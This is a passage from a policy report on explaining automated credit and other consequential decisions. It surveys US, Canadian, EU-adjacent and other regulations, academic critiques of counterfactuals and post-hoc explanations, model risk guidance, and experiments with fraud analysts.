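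The 2023 circular warned lenders against relying on the sample checklist. Ticking a box was enough only if the reason was specific and one of the principal reasons for the decision. The bureau had in mind models that use data from outside a credit file, such as where people shop. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

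Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the bureau had departed from existing law and created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. The commentary gives that view some support. It doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted, so a lender can reasonably ask how much detail "specific" requires. The counterargument is that a two-word reason covering all of a person's spending gives her no way to recognise an error or change anything.

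The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains, because the Act, Regulation B and the commentary do not exempt complex models, so a lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still has a legal problem. Lenders no longer have the bureau's official statement on what counts as specific enough for unusual data, or its warning that explanations from post-hoc tools need validation.

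### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two American states are adding duties that apply beyond credit. California's privacy regulator has adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

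Before using the technology, a business must tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the technology processed her data to produce its output, with enough information about the logic to understand this, and how the business used that output. The business may withhold trade secrets. The regulations may change little for the refused applicant, because California's privacy act exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. They will matter more to people who apply for jobs or housing.

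Colorado's law covers lending, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act that had never taken effect in its original form. The new law will apply to decisions on or after 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. It covers any consequential decision that technology "materially influences", so a loan refusal can still be covered when a loan officer is involved.

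Colorado's law gives the deployer 30 days after an adverse outcome to send a plain-language description of the technology's role, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision, include a simple way to request more information about the technology and the data it used, and explain the person's rights to correct false data and to have a human meaningfully review the decision. A description of a model's role can leave out the reasons for its output. For example, "Our model estimated your risk, and we refused you because the estimate was too high" describes a role but would not satisfy Regulation B. The state's attorney general must clarify the requirements in rules due by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

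### Quebec, Australia and the UK

Quebec's rule, in its private-sector privacy act, combines features of the European and American ones. It applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person so by the time it gives her the result. If she asks, it must also give her the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" behind the decision, and tell her that she has the right to have the information corrected. She can put her case to an employee who can review the decision. The refused applicant would get something close to an American list of reasons, plus the data behind them, but only if no officer made the decision.

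Australia's new duty requires much less explanation. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions, which kinds of these decisions the programs make alone, and which kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. A bank could comply with a sentence such as "We use your payment history and debts to assess loan applications automatically." A regulator or journalist could use that sentence to decide where to look, but a refused applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case.

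The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions. Organisations must still provide information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and let people comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest them. People still have the right to ask about the logic behind such decisions. British courts may take into account Court of Justice judgments given since the UK left, including the one about CK, but are not bound by them.

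*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, gives the most detailed advice on what an explanation should contain. It separates the rationale for a decision from five other things people may want explained: who is responsible, what data the organisation used, how it checked for fairness, how it tested safety and performance, and what effects the system may have. The distinction is useful because someone may want to know whom to complain to but not which feature weighed most. The guidance does not bind organisations. The planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions would carry more weight, since courts must take such codes into account where relevant.

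### What reasons and counterfactuals assume about a person's life

The American list of reasons and the counterfactual that the Court of Justice would accept both mention a few features and leave out the rest. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that such explanations are useful only if several assumptions about the person's life and the model are true, and that nothing in the law or the mathematics makes them true.

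One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action a person can take. To change the debt figure in the lender's file, the applicant has to sell something, work more hours, borrow from her family or stop paying for something else, and each may change other features too. If she moves her debt to a relative who does not report loans, her score improves though she still owes as much. The notice does not distinguish between these actions because the model has no information about them.

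Counterfactual methods also commonly assume that changes in different features can be compared using the data alone. They scale each change by how widely the feature varies among past applicants, but a £2,000 reduction in debt may take one person a month to save for and another two years. Such a method would treat the two people alike, and might recommend that someone reduce her debt when she could much more easily correct an error in her payment record.

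Lists and counterfactuals also leave out how a feature matters beyond this decision. An applicant who empties her savings to clear her debt may get the loan and then have no money when her car breaks down. Someone who turns down medical treatment to reduce what she owes has also done what the explanation indicated. The lender's model estimates default, so it cannot account for these harms.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. Advice for next year is good only if the model stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a year to reduce her debt, and meanwhile the lender lowers its limit so that it refuses scores of 30 or more. If she still has a late payment on record from the past year, she will score exactly 30 and the lender will refuse her again, even though its explanation was correct when it gave it. Barocas and colleagues also point out that people expect a model to be monotonic,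 meaning that an improvement in their circumstances never counts against them. A complex model may not be monotonic. It might approve someone with £9,000 of debt and refuse someone with none because she has no record of repaying anything.

A further assumption is that there are only two outcomes, approval and denial. Lenders charge approved applicants different interest rates, so an applicant who makes the smallest change that gets her approved may get the most expensive loan on offer. A larger change might have earned her a better rate, but a counterfactual aimed at approval would not show this.

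Lenders could reduce these problems by learning about each applicant's savings, family and plans, and suggesting a change that suited her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. Explanations are supposed to respect a person's autonomy by letting her decide what to do, but to make them useful the lender would have to collect intimate information about her and judge on her behalf which sacrifices are reasonable. Many people would prefer the two-line notice to an explanation that required this.

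Letting the lender choose among several true explanations is also risky, because it can pick the one that suits its business, such as the change that leads to a profitable loan or the reason least likely to prompt a complaint. Regulation B limits this by forbidding a lender to omit a principal reason, but it still leaves considerable discretion, such as the choice between two approved comparisons. A selective counterfactual can also meet the GDPR's requirement that the explanation match the procedure actually applied.

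The applicant could avoid both problems if she could try out changes herself and see the score for each. She could use what she knows about her own life without having to share it. But every score reveals something about the model, and someone who tried enough combinations could reconstruct it. Four combinations would be enough for the credit model. Barocas and colleagues conclude that giving useful explanations conflicts with keeping the model hidden. A lender that refused to let applicants try out changes could cite that risk. In the EU, under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it would have to submit any trade secrecy claim to an authority or a court.

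## Who should decide whether an explanation is adequate

A lender usually writes the explanation of its own refusal, and it benefits if the applicant accepts it. Laws that require true reasons still leave the lender some choice about which reasons to give. In the credit example, the lender can truthfully name the late payment as the main reason or name only the debt, depending on which applicants it compares her with. If its payment records contain many errors, it has a motive to name only the debt, because she is less likely to dispute the debt.

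### When the two sides want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting cooperative if the people who give and receive an explanation share a goal. Engineers debugging a model share a goal, and the makers of a diagnostic tool partly share one with the doctors who use it. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation against the lender.

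One argument starts from how people use explanations. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to decide whether to trust the lender, contest the refusal or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because they would eventually lose trust by giving false explanations. A lender has less reason to be truthful to a refused applicant, who may never deal with it again.

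Bordt and colleagues then argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so the lender can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference group and even model. On data about German loan applicants, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also trained two models on those data. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same patient differently.

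To check the lender's explanations, an outside examiner would need to run the model on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues say that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. They conclude that in adversarial settings, post-hoc explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful. They add that anyone who wants to give the deployer no discretion would have to forbid complex models and use interpretable ones.

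This argument is convincing where the worry is discrimination, since a lender has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal it. It is weaker when the law regulates the explanation itself. An American lender must state its principal reasons, so an examiner still has to compare its notices with its model, even if the model treats all groups equally. The applicant cannot run the model, so "With low debt, you would have scored 30" gives her information she could not have found herself. Interpretable models would not remove the conflict, because a lender with a two-question decision tree can still choose which question to mention. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this between parties with opposing interests.

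A company can also use explanation tools to make a biased model look harmless. Ulrich Aïvodji and his co-authors named this practice fairwashing in *Fairwashing* (2019). A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), concluded that outsiders would find fairwashing difficult to detect in practice. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists further motives for choosing a convenient explanation, such as avoiding blame or keeping away unwanted applicants, and points out that people refused on unfair grounds lose the chance to contest the decision. This research shows that fairwashing is feasible, but not how often companies do it.

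The choice can also favour the lender when nobody intends to deceive. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites psychological studies indicating that an explainer's values influence which explanation she selects. An analyst who tries three tools and keeps the one whose answer looks sensible may believe she picked the best.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether an explanation is adequate may mean any of three things, and no single body is well placed to settle them all:

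| Question | How to answer it | Who is well placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful to the model? | Run the model on altered applications | Independent reviewers and supervisors who can run the model |
| Can its reader use it? | Test what people like the reader can do with it | The readers themselves, in tests that someone else marks |
| Is it enough in justice? | Argue about what the lender owes the applicant | Legislatures and courts |

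Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because of your debt." The statement correctly describes part of how the model scored her, since low debt would have reduced her score from 60 to 30. She can use it only if she understands which debts the lender counted and how much lower they had to be. Whether it is enough depends on whether the lender is also obliged to tell her that it recorded a late payment, since that record may be wrong.

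Explanation tools cannot show whether a decision is just. McDermid and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of York, distinguish descriptive explanations, which say how a model produced its output, from normative ones, which give good reasons for a decision. The tools supply only descriptive explanations. For example, a lending model gives weight to late payments because doing so made its predictions more accurate during training. If someone asks whether the lender should count a payment that the applicant missed while in hospital, the people who chose the model's data and purpose need to answer.

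### The case for leaving it to the deployer

The lender knows its data, its customers and what it uses the model for. It can test an explanation immediately, whereas an outside body would first have to ask for access. It also has to answer for the decision, so it makes some sense to let the lender decide what evidence it needs.

Large banks try to limit the conflict of interest by separating the people who build a model from those who check it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the aim "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. This can work well for checking faithfulness. If developers claim that SHAP describes the credit model, a reviewer can change the applicant's debt and compare the predicted new score with the model's actual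 score.

The main objection is that the reviewer and the developer have the same employer. She may be independent of the development team, but not of the bank's interest in having fewer complaints. She also has no special authority on what the bank owes an applicant. If the bank bought the model, she may not have enough access to check even whether an explanation is faithful to it. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and the organisation that uses it as one party because their interests usually align, but a lender whose vendor is reluctant to give it access is partly in the applicant's position.

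### Why model risk rules fit complex models badly

Supervisors can require a bank to show them its model and can compare it with what other banks do. They already have rules for checking models, called model risk management rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of these rules, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with financial supervisors.

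Only a couple of the six mention explainability by name, but many of their requirements depend on it. Many of the six say a bank's board and senior managers should understand its models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's logic, assumptions and limits. People who did not build the model must assess whether its design is sound. A bank could do all this quickly for a decision tree with only two questions.

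Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe several problems with applying these requirements to complex models. Read strictly, the rules require a bank to explain how its model arrived at an outcome, but nobody can do that conclusively for a deep neural network. One rule for models that set a bank's capital, the money it must hold against losses, requires "plausible and intuitive" results, but Dutch regulators have pointed out that an AI system's estimate can look odd and still turn out to be better than a traditional one. Some rules prescribe a procedure for changing a model without defining what counts as a change in a system that updates itself as new data arrive.

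Under the rules, banks must also rate each model's risk and apply the requirements more strictly to riskier models. More complex models get higher risk ratings, so a model that nobody can explain must meet the strictest requirements for explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

Models bought from vendors add a further difficulty, which countries handled differently in the rules the paper reviewed. American guidance at the time let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan accepted that a bank might have to validate a model using the best information available. The United Arab Emirates was the strictest, requiring a bank to treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank did not fully understand it.

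There are two objections to having supervisors judge whether explanations are adequate. First, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors' staff will need training to understand what firms submit, and that even interpretable models can be hard to follow. Second, financial supervisors often look at explanations from the bank's side. A model that predicts defaults accurately protects the bank's solvency, regardless of the explanation refused applicants receive. The paper found that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models, and it recommends that they should.

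### Stricter standards for riskier uses, and a waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that banks set explanation standards for each use of a model, with higher standards where more is at stake. A tool that sorts internal documents could meet a lower standard than a model whose decisions the bank must justify to customers or regulators, or one whose errors could cost a great deal of money. A single explanation method may not be informative enough for a complex model, so supervisors might require several, chosen for different readers. Developers could also have to justify using a complex model at all by showing how much it improves on simpler ones under widely differing conditions.

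Their most controversial suggestion is a waiver. A bank could use a complex model that falls short of the explanation standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take account of how risky the use is. In return, the bank would accept safeguards:

- It would test frequently whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, with outsiders doing some of the testing.
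- It would monitor outputs continuously and strengthen its controls on data and its human oversight.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions.
- Where failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

The paper suggests tighter limits for models that determine a bank's capital requirement. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or raise the minimum capital a bank must hold regardless of the model's result.

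The case for a waiver is that accuracy matters to applicants as well as banks. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. A simple model refuses 150 people, of whom 50 would default and 100 would repay. A complex model also refuses 150, of whom 70 would default and 80 would repay. With the complex model, the bank avoids 20 more defaults, and 20 more people who would repay get loans. Forbidding the complex model would give everyone who is refused a clearer letter, but it would deny those 20 people loans.

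But the complex model's mistakes harm the 80 reliable borrowers it refuses. They have the most reason to contest a refusal, and the waiver weakens the explanation they would use to do so. The bank also controls much of the evidence that its model is better, and that evidence is incomplete because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Some of the safeguards don't address the applicants' problem. A model can give repeatable results and still be wrong about the same people every time, and human oversight often misses a model's mistakes.

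How often a bank would need a waiver is also uncertain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. A complex model with only a small advantage should fail the test of being clearly better. A waiver from a supervisor's standard would not change statutory duties, so an American lender would still have to find the principal reasons for its decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give their own views, which do not bind any supervisor.

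### The insurance supervisors' preference for simpler models

Two months earlier, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members in more than 200 jurisdictions, had published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the paper suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. If the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

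All the common tools have limitations, but the IAIS summary does not advise firms to avoid complex models in most decisions about people. For a highly complex system that cannot reach the desired level of explainability, it recommends documented guardrails and human oversight, which are close to the safeguards in the waiver proposal. Under the waiver, the firm must also demonstrate that the complex model is clearly better. The IAIS summary contains no such test, but it advises the firm to consider a simpler model before relying on safeguards.

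The IAIS paper is advice, and Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025) reports that it proposes no new standards. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations had still worried about the draft, arguing in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025) that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete and hold the industry back. That is a fair objection to naming particular tools such as LIME in a rule, but it has less force against asking a firm to try a simpler model, because that request won't become outdated.

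### What supervisors have issued since

The US has moved towards letting banks decide whether an explanation is adequate. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance mentions interpretability measures as one kind of check that may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

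At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 booklet from its examiners' handbook. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet as a precedent for their proposal because it called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

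The new guidance still covers ordinary credit models, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves. An American bank therefore largely sets its own standard for explanations, subject to the law on credit refusals.

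Canada keeps more of the decision under supervision. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. Each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulations and its possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers may assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use, and they report to whoever approves the model.

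An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. This is looser than the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, because the institution need not show that the model clearly outperforms simpler ones. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, is stricter about vendors. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, it reported that firms had asked how to handle "black box" models from third parties and vendors who would not share documentation, but it made no exception for either. It also said that its principles do not depend on the type of algorithm, so they apply to generative AI.

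Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management are similarly broad, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the draft published in November 2025 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists the final version as issued on 7 October 2026. Its requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle start a year later.

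Neither the American nor the Canadian text sets a minimum level of faithfulness or specifies how many readers must understand an explanation. Canadian supervisors can ask a bank for its standard and for evidence that a reviewer applied it. An applicant in either country cannot tell from these rules whether the explanation she received is good enough.

### What technical standards can settle

Specialists outside any one lender could agree on terms and tests, and buyers could then write them into contracts with vendors. Several bodies have begun this work. NIST, the American standards institute, published four principles in 2021: a system should give reasons for its outputs, the people who read those reasons should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. IEEE 7001, a standard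 from the engineers' association IEEE, defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, covers objectives and approaches for making AI systems explainable.

All three are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them. They also leave the hardest judgements open. For example, a lender that accepts NIST's principle that readers should understand an explanation must still decide which readers to test and what share must pass.

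Bordt and colleagues point out that researchers can devise checks to exclude unreasonable methods, such as one whose output does not depend on the model, but no check can establish which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. A standard could forbid image maps that fail such checks, or require every Shapley value to be reported with its reference, but even a better-drafted standard would not establish whether the late payment or the debt is the main reason for the refusal. A committee could choose one reference for everyone, which would at least stop each lender from choosing its own, but that would be a policy choice and should be open to debate as such.

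Bordt and colleagues also quote the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation distracts people from better remedies. If the duty becomes a formality, a certificate could make an explanation look sound without helping the person who receives it.

### Professional judgement

Doctors have a stronger claim than most readers to judge the explanations they use, because they know what evidence would justify a diagnosis and usually want what the patient wants. McDermid and colleagues class them as expert users, who are not the subject of the model's predictions but may be legally and morally accountable for acting on them. A medical college could decide that a heatmap does not adequately explain a model's prediction for a certain kind of scan, much as it sets standards for other evidence.

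The main objection comes from the experiment with biased models described earlier, in which heatmaps did not significantly help hospital clinicians resist wrong predictions. A profession should therefore base its standards on trials that include wrong advice, rather than on which explanations its members find convincing. Accountability can also create a conflict, because a doctor who expects to defend her decisions may prefer an explanation that looks good in the patient's file over one that would make her more careful.

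Loan officers don't belong to a comparable profession with duties to the applicant. The lender controls what they see and how quickly they must decide, so an officer's approval of an explanation adds little to the lender's own approval.

### Affected people and courts

Only the applicant knows whether she can act on an explanation. She may know, for example, that a payment failed because of a fault at the bank, or that paying off £2,000 would take her two years. A lender that never tests its letters on applicants can only guess whether people can act on them.

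An applicant's approval of an explanation is still a poor test of its faithfulness, because people can be satisfied with explanations that are empty or false. She sees one letter and cannot run the model. Bordt and colleagues mention that applicants might pool their decisions and explanations, which would give them some of the access an examiner has. If two people with nearly identical records had received different reasons, a consumer organisation could ask the lender why. Pooling would need many volunteers willing to share their financial details, including some whose applications succeeded.

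Courts are independent of both sides, and they can order disclosure and appoint experts. They can also decide what an applicant is owed, which no test of a model can determine. In the case about the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice ruled that a formula alone was not enough because the woman could not use it to contest the decision.

Courts are slow and hear only from people who sue. Bordt and colleagues doubt that judges can easily tell whether an explanation is acceptable, since each side's expert may offer a defensible one. McDermid and colleagues note that courts are mainly concerned with who is liable for harm, so they usually act after it has happened. A legislature can act before harm occurs and set rules that protect everyone. American law already does this when it requires that applicants be given all the principal reasons for a decision, whether or not they would have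 thought to ask.

A judge who has to decide whether a lender gave the real reasons also needs evidence of what the model did. By the time of the hearing, the lender may have replaced the model, and testing the new one would reveal little about the earlier refusal. Under the Canadian guideline, institutions should keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period. The stated purpose is to have a benchmark or a fallback, but an expert could also use the archived model to run the applicant's case again.

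## How to choose, test and present explanations

Laws and supervisors largely leave a lender to choose its own explanation method and to decide how to test it. Some practical advice comes from people who build such tools. Hall (2019), in *Guidelines for Responsible and Human-Centered Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, set out four guidelines in June 2019, when he worked at the machine learning software company H2O.ai. By November he had two co-authors, and two of the four had changed:

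| June 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Use explanations to enable understanding, not trust | Use explanations to enable understanding |
| Learn how explainable ML is used for nefarious purposes | Unchanged |
| Augment surrogate models with direct explanations | Unchanged |
| Use fully transparent ML mechanisms for systems that affect humans | Use highly interpretable mechanisms for life- or mission-critical ML |

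The November text still says that explanations alone are not enough reason to trust a model. It adds that explanations tend to increase trust as a side effect when people find them acceptable, and that the proper way to earn trust is to test for errors and discrimination. The earlier wording, "not trust", was a more useful warning for deployers, because people also come to trust explanations that are empty or wrong.

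The November version of the fourth guideline covers life-altering or high-value decisions, whereas the June version would also have covered a system that recommends films. Lenders gain little from this narrowing, because Hall and colleagues count lending as life-altering and recommend interpretability wherever people should be able to appeal against a mistake.

### A model that people can explain but should not trust

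Hall and colleagues' main example is a gradient boosting model that predicts which credit card customers will default. Global Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on one feature, the customer's most recent repayment status. They then examined the residuals, which are the differences between the predictions and what happened. The model often predicted default for customers whose latest payment was late but who went on to pay, and it often missed defaults by customers whose latest payment was on time. They concluded that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

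The Shapley values alone could not have supported that conclusion, since a model may rely on one feature simply because it is the best predictor available. The residuals are better evidence, but any model that uses repayment status will make some of its worst mistakes about people whose latest payment was unusual for them. A lender could settle the question by training a second model that relies less on repayment status and comparing the two on new customers. Meanwhile, a letter that gave a late payment as the main reason for a refusal would describe the first model accurately, even if the refusal was a mistake.

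Explanations are also a poor first test for discrimination. Hall and colleagues trained another model on the same data and compared its results for women and men. Women received favourable predictions at 89% of the rate for men, which passes the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American regulators use. But among customers the model expected to repay, women defaulted at only 79% of the rate for men, so men may have been getting credit they could not repay. Comparing the groups revealed this gap, and explanations might then help find the features behind it.

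### Interpretable models and the accuracy they cost

The fourth guideline draws on *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell whether it is wrong in hers.

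One of Rudin's examples is a surrogate model from criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

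Her other arguments concern everyday use. COMPAS scores do not take into account how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not know this. They would see the omission at once in a model they could read. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With a two-feature model like the lender's, about 2% of forms will.

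At least for tables of data with meaningful features, Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models predict less accurately. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the results, correcting the data and training again. She also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

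This evidence comes largely from her own field of work, and the COMPAS comparison shows only that one commercial product is no better than three rules. A better complex model might still beat those rules. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) say instead, in *How can I choose an explainer?*, that simpler models are generally much less accurate, but they give no measurements. Even a small difference can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy across 10,000 loan applications means 100 more applicants misclassified.

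London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Fully justifying medical advice would require knowing the causes at work, and doctors often don't know them. They may prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, before anyone knows how. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that health professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods. A doctor who rejects an accurate model because she cannot understand it may therefore harm her patients.

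One reply is that patients benefit from what the doctor does with a prediction, not from the model's accuracy in a test. If she cannot tell when a model is unsuitable for a patient, she may follow it when she should not, or ignore it when it is right. A less accurate model that she can understand might therefore lead to better treatment, but trials would have to test this.

London's argument depends on checking results, so it is weaker for lending. A hospital can often follow up its patients, but a lender cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it owes applicants reasons in any case. A lender should start with an interpretable model and replace it only if a complex one does measurably better.

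An explanation of an interpretable model can still be unclear. Hall and colleagues recommend using Shapley values alongside interpretable models, and applied them to a customer whom a small decision tree had rated as high risk. The Shapley values attributed part of her rating to features that were not on her path through the tree. Hall and colleagues consider this helpful for writing consistent notices to customers. But a customer could fairly object to a reason based on a feature that the tree did not use to rate her. A letter describing her path through the tree would avoid this problem.

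### What practitioners learned from deploying explanations

At a 2020 workshop that the Partnership on AI helped to organise, 33 people discussed why explanations so rarely reached anyone outside the organisations that produced them. Fifteen worked in machine learning development, nine in policy, six in law and three in design. Bhatt and colleagues' account of the workshop contains the participants' experience and opinions rather than measurements, and it lists no one as representing patients or refused applicants.

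Participants complained that developers expose the workings of a model without asking who needs them and why. An explanation can backfire in the wrong context. For example, someone who reads why an article is inaccurate may hold her existing belief more firmly. Explanations can also widen gaps between people. If a landlord's system explains its refusals, brokers and experienced applicants will know how to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants may keep being refused. One participant suggested simpler models, with explanations that people could act on.

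Lack of training was another obstacle. One participant said data scientists had heard of explanation tools but did not know how to use them. Another, from a financial institution, said data scientists would not ask for training until their careers required it. Doctors need to know how a model tends to fail before they can confidently overrule it, but medical courses have little room for the subject. The account suggests a new profession may emerge to interpret models for clinicians.

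Participants also wanted to see how uncertain a prediction was. A diagnostic model should give lower confidence scores for rare diseases than for common ones, but the scores from many neural networks poorly match how often their predictions are correct. Once developers have corrected these scores, doctors would ideally set the minimum score required for a model to suggest a rare disease.

An explanation can make a model less accurate by changing what people do. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, and the explanation points to her weight. She loses weight, but she still has high blood pressure, which the model does not measure. The model now underestimates her risk, because in its training data lower weight usually went with lower blood pressure. One such patient has little effect on the model's overall accuracy, but if the doctor makes weight loss a standard treatment,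 the model will be wrong about many people.

Nurses and doctors who work with a model learn when to rely on it, so an update can worsen the decisions they make with it even if the model becomes more accurate.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Workshop participants asked for rigorous tests with people, and two experiments at one online retailer show how much the results of such tests depend on their design. The retailer's model gives each card payment a fraud score. Software approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and human analysts review most of those in between.

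Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to accept or reject past payments, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed six features chosen by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who reviewed payments they had not seen before. They used the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment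 time. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300 in the first experiment.

Accuracy treats every mistake as equal, so Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured the share of possible revenue that mistakes would cost the retailer. With the values they chose, the measure is

(0.8 × value of genuine payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer more than rejecting a genuine one of the same value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge and may attract more fraud. The figure of 4 includes the customer's expected future purchases.

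The results were:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost, second experiment | Average time, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
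| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| With random features | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
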